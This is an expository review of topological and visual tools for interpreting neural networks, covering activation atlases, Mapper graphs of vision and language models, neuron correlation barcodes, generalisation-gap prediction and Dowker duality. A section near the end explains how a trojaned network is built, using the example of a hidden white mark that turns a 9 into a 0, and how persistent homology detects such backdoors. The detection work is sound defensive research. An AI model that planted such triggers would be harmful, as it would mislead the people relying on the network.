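The atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, has recognisable regions. Animal heads fill one corner. Below them come fur, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which turns into beaches and open water. Other regions show lettering, buildings, and fruit arranged mostly by colour. A large region shows people, which a list of the network's possible answers would not have revealed, because very few ImageNet classes are specifically about people. The labels in that region are for things people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie".

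Atlases of successive layers show regions dividing and merging. Mixed4a has a vague area of mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people are in separate areas, with some fruit and food between them. The tiles that support "cabbage" show simple textures in an early layer, leaves of no particular plant in mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls in the last layer. Separate tiles for sand and water both support "sandbar" in mixed4c, and a single tile combines them in the last layer.

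These comparisons are by eye. UMAP lays out each layer from scratch, so the same feature can appear in a different place in each atlas, and nothing links a tile in one atlas to a tile in the next. The change in the cabbage tiles is better evidence than the shape of the regions, because attribution selects those tiles regardless of their position.

Attribution also shows how classes share parts. At mixed4d, the tiles that support "fireboat" form separate clusters of windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network needs the background, water for fireboats and buildings for streetcars, to tell the two apart. Carter and colleagues say that they picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate how the network can combine features but not how often it does so.

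### Testing the map with a baseball

The strongest evidence in the study comes from using the map to predict mistakes. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues drew a second kind of atlas containing only activations that contribute to at least one of them. Its horizontal axis is the difference between an activation's attributions to the two classes. In the atlas for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one tile on the shark side looked like a baseball, and its strongest attribution was to "baseball". They concluded that the network was using the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

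If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. A small baseball did change the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Another comparison suggested that the network recognised scuba divers' air tanks using features it also used for steam locomotives. A third attempt, adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan to make the network classify it as a wok, worked less well.

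The team then tried ten patches for each of these comparisons on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the target class for about 40% of images, or about half when the team chose the best corner and size for each image.

These results show that an idea taken from the map can predict what the network does with a new image. They do not test the layout of the atlas, because the baseball's position on the horizontal axis came from attribution rather than from its neighbours on a plane. The control, a patch of random noise, rules out the possibility that any patch covering part of the whale would have had the same effect, but it doesn't show how much better the chosen patches work than pictures of other objects. Carter and colleagues tested only one model, and note that patches designed by an optimisation program fool networks far more reliably.

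### TopoAct: branches and loops

*TopoAct* uses 300,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each class, and again takes one random patch from each photograph. Its filter is the length of the activation vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which measures how strongly the layer responds overall. The tool covers the range of lengths with 70 intervals, which overlap by 20, 30 or 50 per cent.

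The clustering program, DBSCAN, finds dense spots, where at least five points lie within a distance ε of a central point. It joins dense spots that are within ε of each other and discards points that aren't near any. Rathore and colleagues either fixed ε at 1,000 or chose a value for each layer from the typical distance to a point's fifth-nearest neighbour. The tool can display each node as a generated picture of its average activation, as the atlas does.

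A branch is a place where one chain of nodes splits into two. In mixed4c, the node at one branch holds 381 patches, whose most common classes are rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. The mixture makes sense when one follows the two chains from this node. One leads to the legs of dogs and horses, and the other to human faces. Photographs of rugby players and elephants contain both legs and faces, and photographs of wigs contain faces. In a later layer, a branch separates the faces of birds from those of mammals.

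Loops seem to link different parts of similar animals. One loop of six nodes, mostly dogs and foxes, passes through fur, the nose area, ears, and eyes. A Mapper graph has no equivalent of the bar length that shows how large a hole is in persistent homology. Yan and Sevastjanova's later work on Mapper, described below, leaves out all loops because small ones can be artefacts.

Rathore and colleagues checked the leg and face branches with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most. The two branches pointed in different directions and stood apart from about 86,000 patches in the surrounding region. In a UMAP layout of the whole layer, the same patches were scattered. The PCA check confirms that the legs and faces are distinct groups in activation space, but it provides less evidence about whether they meet at the node where the graph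 joins them.

The choice of filter also encourages branching. InceptionV1's neurons never give negative outputs, so two activation vectors of length s can be at most s√2 apart. With ε fixed at 1,000, any two patches of the same length below about 700 are therefore close enough to join, whatever they show. Stronger responses can be more than ε apart, so they can form separate branches. The split from a trunk of weak, mixed responses into strong, specific ones is therefore partly a result of the settings. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, which uses the same filter, found this pattern in ResNet-18, with mixed classes at low lengths and single classes at high ones. The contents of the branches are still more informative about the network than the fact that the branches exist.

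### Closeness on a plane and edges in a graph

| | Activation atlas | TopoAct |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled point | The response to one patch | The response to one patch |
| Displayed item | The average of the patches in one square of the plane | A cluster of patches with similar lengths and nearby positions in activation space |
| Closeness on the page | The patches were probably neighbours before UMAP flattened them | No meaning beyond the edges |
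| Edge | None | The two clusters share at least one patch |

An edge means that two clusters share at least one patch, which one can check by listing the shared patches. Two clusters of 400 patches get an edge even if they share only one, so *TopoAct* draws thicker edges between clusters with more overlap. It measures overlap as the number of patches in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them.

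Two clusters can be close in activation space without an edge between them, because clusters from the same interval, or from intervals that don't overlap, never share a patch.

Rathore and colleagues argue that their graph keeps more of the original structure than the atlas because they cluster the points before any flattening. They also say that UMAP's nearest-neighbour graph doesn't capture loops or branches. That seems too strong, since Naitzat and colleagues computed loops from nearest-neighbour graphs. The graph can contain a loop, but the atlas shows only the flattened layout, where the loop may be broken or squashed.

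### Paths, averages and rare inputs

Some paths across the atlas of mixed4c appear to follow a meaningful quantity. Along one, the number of people grows from a single person to a crowd, and another goes from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Carter and colleagues warn that they drew these paths on the finished two-dimensional map and don't know what the paths do in activation space. Neighbors on the map could be far apart in that space, just as flattening a globe can put places from opposite hemispheres side by side. To test a path, one could measure the distances in activation space between successive averages along it, or look for real image patches whose activations lie between them.

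The averages can also be misleading, because the average of points on a curved surface may not lie on the surface. Suppose one square of the grid held views of the rotating object from the first section at 0°, 90° and 180°, with responses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their average would be (0, 0.33), a response that no view of the object produces. You couldn't tell this from the generated picture, because multiplying v by a constant doesn't change which picture has the highest score. The picture would show the object at 90°, as if all three photographs had been taken from that angle.

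Responses in InceptionV1 are never negative, so averaging blends them rather than cancelling them out. Averaging the responses to a patch of fur and a patch of water leaves both sets of neurons active at half strength, and the resulting picture may show something that no photograph contains. Clustering in the original space reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. At the node in *TopoAct* where birds and mammals divide, the generated picture looks like a bird's left profile combined with a dog's right profile.

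Carter and colleagues also considered this problem, noting that the centre of a cluster found by an algorithm such as k-means is close to real activations by definition, while the average of a grid square may not be. They tried several clustering methods but found the resulting pictures less interpretable, so they kept the grid, even though its tiles match real responses somewhat less closely.

Rare inputs can disappear from both maps. In a layer with 14 × 14 patches per image, leaving out a border one patch wide gives 144 patches, from which one is sampled per image. If every image of some class has a small detail that affects only one of these patches, a sample of 300 images per class, as in *TopoAct*, would contain about two examples of the detail. DBSCAN needs five points to start a cluster. The atlas has roughly 1,000 images per class and would include about seven examples, but it might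 average them with many other patches in the same square. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations were often enough for an atlas, but this is reassuring only about common features.

### Mapper graphs of language models

The same methods work on text, with tokens as points. Rathore and colleagues applied theirs to BERT, using 81,857 tokens from 4,780 sentences. In the last layer, a chain of nodes containing "me" and "my" split into a branch for each. The "me" in "I was riding on me bike" was placed in the "my" branch, presumably because it means "my" in the speaker's dialect. This case is more convincing than a clean split would be, because grouping by spelling would have put the token in the "me" branch. A language researcher who worked with the team picked out this and other patterns as interesting, so they were found by browsing rather than by a planned test.

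In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) used Mapper on RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT that they had fine-tuned to recognise offensive tweets. Each point is the final-layer vector the model uses to classify one tweet. Five people had labelled each tweet, so the researchers could separate clear cases from three-to-two splits.

On the contested tweets, 98 per cent of the graph's connected components were at least 90 per cent uniform in the label the model predicted, but only 31.5 per cent were that uniform in the label most people chose. On tweets with unanimous labels, 81.8 per cent of components were that uniform in the label people chose. Rair and colleagues conclude that the model confidently predicts one label across whole regions even where people disagree.

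The 98 per cent figure is less surprising than it sounds, because the model computes its prediction from the same vector that places the tweet in the graph. Nearby tweets will therefore nearly always get the same prediction. The figure is an average over six filters, two of them random projections. The results vary little between filters, which suggests that the clustering matters more than the filter. The gap between predictions and human labels is more informative, because the human labels of these test tweets are not used to build the graph.

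For this model, UMAP drew the offensive tweets as one compact cluster, whereas Mapper spread them over many regions. Rair and colleagues favour the Mapper picture, but they report that the graph broke into too many fragments with more than 50 intervals and lost detail with fewer than 30. The number of regions therefore depends on the number of intervals chosen as well as on the model.

*Explainable Mapper* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) compared three views of the possessive pronouns in a middle layer of BERT. PCA mixed "my", "your" and "our" on one side and "her", "his" and "their" on the other. UMAP split the six words into five mostly separate clusters. Mapper produced one connected component that branched into a node for each word, showing an overlap between the words that was not visible in the UMAP layout.

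Their tool can also trace routes between nodes. A language model turns a sentence from one node into a sentence from another through a series of small edits, keeping the word of interest. The tool runs each version through BERT and marks the nearest node. Each step is therefore a real input with real activations, unlike a point on a line drawn across an atlas. In one example with the word "about", 13 intermediate sentences led from "about 20 minutes" to having doubts about something. The route crossed three components with no edges between them, so a series of small changes in wording need not follow a continuous path in the graph.

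Yan and Sevastjanova's tool has a language model describe what the tokens in a node have in common. To check a description, the tool makes small changes to the sentences the tokens come from, keeps the changed versions that stay near the node, and has the model write a new description. If the two descriptions are similar, the first is stable. Yan and colleagues stress that a stable description can still be wrong.

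### Later atlases

Researchers soon adapted the atlas. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) used the same steps to study networks of different widths. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) narrowed the atlas to a single feature to show the different ways images excite or inhibit it. It also passed each generated picture back through the network and coloured the picture's border by the feature's actual response. This is a useful check on averaged activations because it makes it easy to spot pictures that don't produce the expected response.

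*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) addressed the lack of alignment between layers by starting every layer's UMAP layout from the same coordinates. It also applied UMAP to both the rows and the columns of one activation matrix. The rows gave a map of 9,984 test images, and the columns gave a map of 17,280 neurons, which grouped neurons with similar responses.

Other maps that look like atlases plot neurons or learned features instead of inputs. *DORA* (2022) credits Carter's team as the inspiration for its "representation atlas", but each point is one of the 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps 36,864 learned features by the similarity of descriptions written by another language model, so two features can be close even if they are never active on the same text.

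## What does the shape of a set of neurons show?

The last two sections treated inputs as points. Treating neurons as points instead shows how the parts of a network relate to one another. Researchers have used this approach mainly to predict properties of the whole network, such as how well it will perform on new data or whether someone has tampered with it. There are at least three ways to represent neurons as points, and they differ in how they position those points.

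| | Functional graph | Activation graph | Weight cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | A neuron in any layer | A neuron, an input pixel or an output | One small grid of a neuron's weights |
| What links two points | Their responses rise and fall together, or in opposition | One sends a strong signal to the other | Their weights form similar patterns |
| Inputs needed | Many | One | None |

### The functional graph

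The functional graph is a neuron cloud with a distance based on correlation. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, define the distance between neurons i and j as

d(i, j) = 1 − |corr(i, j)|

where corr is the correlation between their activation profiles. The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1 or −1, and 1 when the neurons are uncorrelated. Neurons from every layer go into the same graph, and two of them can be close even if no connection joins them in the network.

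The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of the correlation, which changes the shape. In the rotating-object example, suppose neurons a, −a and b respond with cos θ, −cos θ and cos(θ − 45°). They peak when the object is at 0°, 180° and 45°, and the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between their peaks.

| Pair | Correlation | Distance without the sign | Distance with the sign (1 − corr) |
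|---|---|---|---|
| a and −a | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| a and b | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| −a and b | −0.71 | 0.29 | 1.71 |

If we ignore the sign, a and −a coincide and the three neurons make only two distinct points, whereas if we keep it, a and −a are as far apart as two neurons can be. Ignoring the sign makes sense for studying what information the neurons carry, because a later layer can turn a into −a with a negative weight.

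This distance is not a metric, the mathematical term for a distance that behaves like length. Two different neurons can be at distance 0, as a and −a are. The distance between two neurons can also be greater than the total distance through a third. If neuron c responds with sin θ, it is uncorrelated with a, so the distance from a to c is 1. But the distances from a to b and from b to c are each 0.29, for a total of 0.59.

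As Ballester and colleagues explain, neither problem prevents us from using persistent homology, because the Vietoris–Rips construction only needs a number for each pair of points. They also show that √(1 − corr²) satisfies the triangle inequality and adds the edges in the same order. It therefore gives the same holes, but they begin and end at different values of r.

Correlation is undefined for a neuron that gives the same response to every input, so these constant neurons are dropped from the graph. The argument for dropping them is that they only add a fixed amount to later layers. But whether a neuron is constant depends on the sample. A neuron that responds only to boats is constant in a sample without boats, so it would be missing from the graph.

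A loop needs at least four neurons. Suppose four neurons peak at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Each is 0.29 from two of the others and 1 from the third, so they form a loop that lasts from r = 0.29 to r = 1. The link that closes the loop joins the neurons at 135° and 0°, whose correlation is −0.71. If the distance keeps the correlation's sign, the four neurons never form a loop, because this link appears only at 1.71, after all the other links have formed.

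### The activation graph of one input

A single input gives each neuron only one number, so there is nothing to correlate. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, instead built a graph from the network's own connections. Its vertices are the neurons, the input pixels and the outputs. The edge from vertex u to vertex v in the next layer has weight

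φ(u, v) = |w h|

where h is the activation of u on this input and w is the weight of the connection. An activation of 2 sent through a weight of −0.5 gives an edge of weight 1.

Edges enter the graph from heaviest to lightest, and the barcode records how separate pieces form and merge. Each piece is a subgraph, a set of connections that carry strong signals during one forward pass. Gebhart and colleagues used only these pieces because they found it less clear what a loop would mean for the network's answer.

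They used the graphs to study adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. One explanation for these errors is that the alteration adds traces of the wrong class. If so, a picture of a trainer that the network misclassifies as a sandal would activate some of the same connections as pictures of real sandals.

The experiments used small four-layer networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. Most adversarial images had more edges in their subgraphs than the originals did. Gebhart and colleagues looked for these extra edges in the subgraphs of ordinary images from the class that the network had wrongly chosen, and found that the edges did not match that class or any other. They conclude that an adversarial change works by disturbing the signals that the original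 image already produces, with effects that build up in later layers.

In a second test, they trained a simple classifier to identify an image's class from its subgraphs. They then gave it 2,000 adversarial images that the network had misclassified. The classifier recovered the true class for 70 to 83 per cent of them, depending on the network and data set.

This suggests that information about the true class survives inside the network even when the final answer is wrong. But the graph includes edges from the input pixels, and an adversarial image has almost the same pixels as the original, so the classifier may have recovered some of the classes from the image itself. Repeating the test with only the edges in later layers would show how much of the information reaches those layers.

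*Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) outlines an earlier detection method that uses loops instead of components. It reports that the subgraphs behind the most persistent loops differ between adversarial and unaltered inputs.

Rescaling a neuron makes the edges into it heavier or lighter, so it can change the activation graph without changing the network's behaviour, just as it can change Euclidean distances in the rotating-object example. The functional graph stays the same.

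### Neurons placed by their weights

The third construction compares trained weights instead of activations. A neuron in a convolutional layer has a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, for each channel of the layer below. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, treated each grid as a point with nine coordinates. They subtracted the average from each grid and scaled all the grids to the same length, so that only the pattern of weights mattered. A neuron with 64 input channels supplies 64 points, so each point represents part of a neuron.

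Before looking for a shape, they removed the points in sparse regions. They measured the distance from each point to its kth nearest neighbour, then kept a fixed share of the points, those with the smallest distances. For example, 100 networks trained on MNIST gave 6,400 points from their first layers. Keeping 30 per cent of these, with k = 200, left 1,920 points.

These points formed a circle, which appeared both in a Mapper graph and as one long bar in the barcode. Each grid on the circle detects an edge, a boundary between light and dark. The points form a circle because the direction of the edge turns steadily from one grid to the next, and after a full turn the pattern is back where it started.

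The density threshold affects the shape. In networks trained on colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the first-layer barcode had one long-lasting loop. When Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson kept the densest 35 per cent of the points, with k = 100, they found three circles. The two weaker circles each crossed the edge-detector circle twice and did not cross each other. Carlsson and others had found the same arrangement in small patches of natural photographs. The threshold keeps only the most common patterns, so a shape found this way may not describe the rest of the layer.

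They also examined VGG16, a deeper classifier with 13 convolutional layers that others had trained on ImageNet. The first layer has only 192 grids, too few to show a clear shape. After they discarded 60 per cent of the points in layer 2 and 70 per cent in layers 3 to 12, the main structure in all these layers was the circle of edge detectors. The last layer had a different main structure, and several of the later layers contained patterns not predicted from the analysis of photographs.

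The evidence for VGG16 comes from Mapper graphs and is open to some doubt because of how the settings were chosen. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson used each point's position along the two main directions of variation as the filter, partly because it "often gave the best-looking graphs". They report that other filters gave similar results.

The shape can appear and disappear during training. In the first layer of the colour CIFAR-10 networks, the circle appeared after 300 training steps, broke apart at 500 and returned at 1,500 with smaller structures inside it. The circle appeared in the second layer at 1,000 steps. The greyscale networks also formed a first-layer circle at 400 steps, but the fully trained ones had five clusters. Since the researchers used the same Mapper settings throughout each sequence, these changes are evidence that the circle reflects the weights rather than the settings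 alone.

To test whether the circle is useful, they fixed a network's first-layer weights to an ideal circle of edge detectors, trained the rest of the network on MNIST, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracy was 28 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for fixed random weights and 11 per cent for ordinary training. Random guessing would give about 10 per cent.

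The gain shows that evenly spaced edge detectors help a network handle unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show that the closed loop itself matters. A comparison with a first layer whose edge detectors are missing one range of directions would test that better.

### Predicting the generalisation gap

A network is usually more accurate on the examples it learned from than on new ones, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. Measuring it normally requires a test set of labelled examples kept out of training. Several studies have tried to estimate the gap from correlations between neurons' activations on the training data alone.

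Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019), in *What does it mean to learn in deep networks*, studied LeNet, an early convolutional network, as it learned to read handwritten digits. They linked neurons whose correlation exceeded a threshold and counted the loops in the resulting graph. Lowering the threshold makes the graph denser, and the number of loops peaks at some density. This density shifted quickly at the start of training, settled between epochs 8 and 32 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and then moved back. They suggest stopping training when it starts to move back, because from then on the network is memorising its examples.

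VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, followed the same pattern. The peak reached its lowest density at epoch 80. After that, accuracy kept rising on the training images but fell slightly on the test images, as the rule predicts.

In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (2020), the same group estimated the size of the gap. They used the barcode of the loops, with each neuron's responses averaged over the positions in an image. From the bars they calculated the average length, λ, and the average midpoint, μ, and combined them in a linear formula:

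estimated gap = c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃

Gaps tended to be smaller in networks with longer bars (average correlation −0.76) and larger in networks with later midpoints (0.82). The estimates of test performance were off by an average of 8.5 percentage points for recognising objects, 5.5 for recognising facial movements and 4.6 for labelling each pixel of an image.

The formula is less accurate than a labelled test set, although Corneanu and colleagues describe the two as equally accurate. When they fitted the formula without one of the object data sets and then applied it to that data set, the average error ranged from about 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on the network and the data set. For a network with 90 per cent accuracy, a test set of 10,000 images has a typical sampling error of only about 0.3 points. The formula also depends on test sets indirectly, because fitting c₁, c₂ and c₃ requires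 other networks whose gaps are already known.

Ballester and colleagues compared the functional graph with other ways of predicting the gap. They used networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation: 96 trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN. Each set covered a range of designs and gaps. They compared their predictions with those of the three winning teams:

- Interpex measured how consistently a network's internal activations group the classes.
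- Always Generalize measured how well the network copes with altered versions of its training images.
- BrAIn used a graph built from the network's internal activations.

A graph of all the neurons would have been too large, because the number of possible triangles grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Even 3,000 neurons can form about 4.5 billion triangles. Ballester and colleagues therefore drew 20 samples of 3,000 neurons from each network, favouring those that responded most strongly to at least one input. They computed the correlations from 2,000 training images and averaged the results over the samples.

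They then fitted a linear formula to half of the networks and tested it on the other half, repeating this with different splits. The table gives the average R² on the networks left out of the fit. A score of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average gap, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Method | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|
| Functional graph | 0.56 | 0.93 |
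| Interpex | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The functional graph came second on both sets. On the SVHN networks, its difference from Interpex was not statistically significant. On the CIFAR-10 networks, it was far behind Always Generalize, which does not examine neurons. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Ballester and colleagues tried 33 combinations of barcode summaries and reported the best one for each set.

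The best summaries were simple averages and standard deviations of the values of r at which bars begin and end. Summaries that concentrate on the longest bars did worse. Here the short bars help with the prediction, although the usual practice is to treat them as noise.

Part of the success may come from detecting a network's depth. The barcode summaries formed clear clusters by depth, and Ballester and colleagues note that depth strongly influences the gap, so a formula that used only the number of layers might also score well. Among networks of the same depth, those whose bars ended later on average, with less variation, still tended to have smaller gaps. This suggests that depth is not the whole explanation, but a direct comparison with a depth-only formula would show how much the topology adds.

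The two groups' findings don't combine into a simple rule. A bar's end is its midpoint plus half its length, so a bar can end later because it is longer or because its midpoint is later. Corneanu and colleagues associate longer bars with smaller gaps and later midpoints with larger gaps.

A related approach follows one network through training. Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set*, found that the change in a network's barcode between stages of training correlates with its accuracy on held-out data. The correlation could arise because both the barcode and the accuracy settle as training finishes. To predict accuracy, the method would have to distinguish networks that settle at different accuracies.

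### Detecting trojaned networks

A trojaned network has a hidden flaw that an attacker planted through its training data. For example, the attacker adds a small white mark to some pictures of the digit 9 and labels them 0. The network then classifies ordinary 9s correctly but classifies any 9 with the mark as 0. The person who receives the network usually has only a few ordinary images and doesn't know what the mark looks like.

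Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for such flaws in neuron correlations. They used the distance 1 − corr, which keeps the sign of the correlation, and put neurons from all layers in one graph. Trojaned and clean networks trained on MNIST had significantly different barcodes. The trojaned networks had long-lasting loops that joined neurons near the input to neurons near the output.

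Zheng and colleagues interpret these loops as shortcuts. A neuron near the output must respond strongly to the attacker's mark, whatever else is in the picture, so its activation follows the activation of an early neuron that detects the mark. They compare this to a reflex, in which a signal triggers a response without passing through the usual stages.

The loops can suggest which neurons to examine, but they do not identify the ones responsible. Many paths can surround the same hole, and the program reports only one, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A more direct test would be to disable the neurons on the reported path and check whether the mark still changes the network's answer.

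They also prove that a trojaned network and a clean one can have very different barcodes. The proof constructs an artificial data set and two networks, each with two hidden layers of four neurons. It doesn't show that every trojaned network will differ this way from a clean one.

This first analysis used images with the attacker's mark. The task is harder with ordinary images alone, because a neuron that responds only to the mark would be constant and have no correlations to measure. Zheng and colleagues built a separate detector for this case and report that it outperformed existing methods on artificial networks and on networks from a detection competition.

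### Neurons with mixed meanings

The main objection to using neurons as points is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which is the problem that led researchers to learned features. Gebhart and colleagues cite earlier work which found that networks mostly spread information across many neurons, and that a neuron in one network may have no counterpart in another. If a neuron is not a meaningful unit, the shape of a set of neurons may have no meaningful interpretation either.

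Mixed neurons can create a loop. Suppose dogs and lettering appear in photographs independently and equally often. One neuron responds to dogs, another to lettering, and a third to both. A fourth responds to dogs but is suppressed by lettering. If p and q are the responses to dogs and lettering, the four neurons respond with p, q, p + q and p − q.

The first two are uncorrelated with each other, and so are the last two. Every other pair has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71. The distances are therefore the same as for the four neurons that peaked at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, so the barcode has the same loop, from 0.29 to 1. The earlier loop came from an object turning in a circle, but this one comes from neurons that mix two unrelated things, and nothing in the photographs is circular. The functional graph can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

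The usual reply is that a property of the whole network can be predicted even if individual neurons have no meaning. A barcode summary can measure how similar the neurons' responses are overall, and this may be related to the generalisation gap. Two results support this reply. Corneanu and colleagues found similar patterns of correlation when they used random subsets of a network's neurons. When Ballester and colleagues recomputed the barcodes from images of one class at a time, the results resembled those from all classes together for most of the networks with very high or very low accuracy.

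The reply works for prediction but not for every explanation based on it. Ballester and colleagues suggest that a loop is a group of neurons that have learned similar features, and that longer-lasting loops contain a greater variety of features. The dogs-and-lettering loop lasts as long as any loop of four neurons with those correlations, but it involves only two features. Rotating the activation space would also change which mixtures the neurons represent, which would change the functional graph.

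For prediction, it matters more whether a formula fitted to some networks works on different ones. The results above come almost entirely from image classifiers, and the errors of up to 22 points on a new data set show that success on familiar data may not carry over. The language-model studies in the earlier sections mostly use prompts, tokens or attention heads as points, so they do not test these formulas. Modern networks are also so large that, according to Ballester and colleagues, the calculation can include less than 1 per cent of their neurons. A prediction for a large language model would therefore depend heavily on how the researcher chose the sample.

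## When must inputs and neurons have the same shape?

An input cloud and a neuron cloud come from the same activation matrix, but their barcodes can differ. In the rotating-object example, the eight inputs form a ring, but two neurons are too few to form one. A theorem that C. H. Dowker proved in 1952 implies that the inputs and neurons must have the same holes if the matrix contains only zeros and ones and points are joined when they share a response, rather than when they are close together.

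### Dowker's theorem on a ring

Suppose each entry in the table is 1 if the neuron fires on the input and 0 if it doesn't. The table then defines two simplicial complexes:

- The input complex has one point per input. A set of inputs becomes a filled piece when at least one neuron fires on all of them.
- The neuron complex has one point per neuron. A set of neurons becomes a filled piece when at least one input makes all of them fire.

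The neuron or input that justifies a filled piece is its witness. *A Functorial Dowker Theorem and Persistent Homology of Asymmetric Networks* (Chowdhury and Mémoli, 2018) states Dowker's result that the two complexes have the same homology in every dimension, so their Betti numbers are equal.

A ring of six inputs and six neurons, each firing on two adjacent inputs, is small enough to check by hand.

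| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose neuron A fires on inputs 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and so on until F fires on 6 and 1. In the input complex, each neuron adds an edge between the two inputs it fires on. No neuron fires on three inputs, so there are no filled triangles and the complex is a hollow hexagon. In the neuron complex, each input adds an edge between the two neurons that fire on it, so input 2 joins A and B, input 3 joins B and C, and so on until input 1 joins F and A. This is also a hollow hexagon, and both complexes have b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 1.

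A proof by Björner, which Vaupel and Dunn outline, shows why this always works. For each neuron, take the filled piece made of all the inputs on which it fires. Together these pieces cover the input complex. Where several pieces overlap, the inputs those neurons share form a single filled piece, which can always shrink to a point. By the nerve lemma, the input complex therefore has the same shape as the nerve of this cover. The nerve joins neurons exactly when they share an input, so it is the neuron complex.

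The two complexes can still look different. Yoon (2024), in *Short, New Proofs of Dowker Duality*, works through an example with a four-by-four table. Both complexes have one piece and one loop, but one is a hollow triangle with an extra edge attached at a corner, and the other is a hollow triangle with a filled triangle attached to one side.

Because the inputs and neurons give the same holes, a researcher can compute them from whichever set has fewer points. For a layer with 512 neurons and a million inputs, that is the set of neurons. The choice still affects what other measurements mean. *Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* (2016), a review of topological tools for neuroscience, notes that swapping the two sets shifts the focus from individual neurons to patterns of joint activity.

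### A neuron that fires on everything

If we add a neuron G that fires on all six inputs, every set of inputs has G as a witness, so the input complex becomes one solid piece. Each input now makes three neurons fire, which fills in a triangle in the neuron complex. Input 2, for example, fills in the triangle A, B, G. The six triangles meet at G and fill the hexagon. Both loops disappear, as the theorem requires.

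The inputs are still in the same circular order, and the original six neurons respond to them as before. The shape computed from the inputs matches the one computed from the neurons, but neither contains the ring. In practice, a neuron like G could result from setting the threshold for "firing" too low.

Vaupel and Dunn describe a way to recover the loop by counting witnesses, the neurons that a set of inputs has in common. If a set needs at least two witnesses to be included, adjacent inputs are still joined. Inputs 1 and 2, for example, share both A and G. Three inputs in a row share only G, so their triangle is no longer filled and the hexagon reappears.

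The same rule doesn't work for the neurons. A and G fire together on two inputs, but A and B fire together on only one. G keeps its edges to the other six neurons and all other edges are removed, leaving a star with no loop. Dowker's theorem applies when one witness is enough to include a piece, and its conclusion can fail when the rule depends on the number of witnesses.

A brain recording may contain several groups of neurons that track different things, such as position and head direction. Counting on the neuron side, by requiring each set of neurons to fire together in several time slices, can separate these groups. Vaupel and Dunn therefore combine the two counts in one family of complexes, called a bifiltration, and prove an extended form of the duality that relates its row and column descriptions.

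### Real-valued activations

Activations are usually real numbers, but a threshold t turns them into ones where the activation is at least t and zeros elsewhere. Lowering t can only change zeros to ones, so both complexes can only grow. Chowdhury and Mémoli proved that the match between the two complexes stays consistent as they grow, so the input barcode and the neuron barcode are identical. *Topology of cognitive maps* (2022) uses the same kind of threshold for tuning curves, which describe how strongly a brain cell responds to each value of a variable.

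The four hand-written features in the rotating-object table (East, North, West and South) show this match. For both the inputs and the features, a loop appears when t falls to 0.71 and lasts until t reaches 0. With ordinary distances, the loops among the inputs, the decoder directions and the activation profiles all had different bars.

Dowker's theorem guarantees that the neuron complex and the input complex have the same shape, but this may not be the shape of the input cloud. The original two neurons can't form a loop at any threshold, so the input complex can't contain one either. Yet the Euclidean distances between the same inputs give a clear ring.

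Ordinary distances offer no such guarantee because they compare whole rows or whole columns, so two points can be close without any single witness. The two shapes can differ even when every entry is 0 or 1, as in the ring of six. The inputs and the neurons each have one loop under Euclidean distance, from r = 1.41 to r = 2, but the neurons have two loops under the functional graph's distance, 1 − |corr|.

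The extra loop arises because adjacent neurons have a correlation of 0.25, while every other pair has a correlation of −0.5. When the sign is ignored, non-adjacent neurons are closer together (0.5) than adjacent ones (0.75). At r = 0.5, A, C and E form one filled triangle, and B, D and F form another. Three edges connect the triangles, creating two independent loops that last until r = 0.75.

### A cheaper complex with a weaker guarantee

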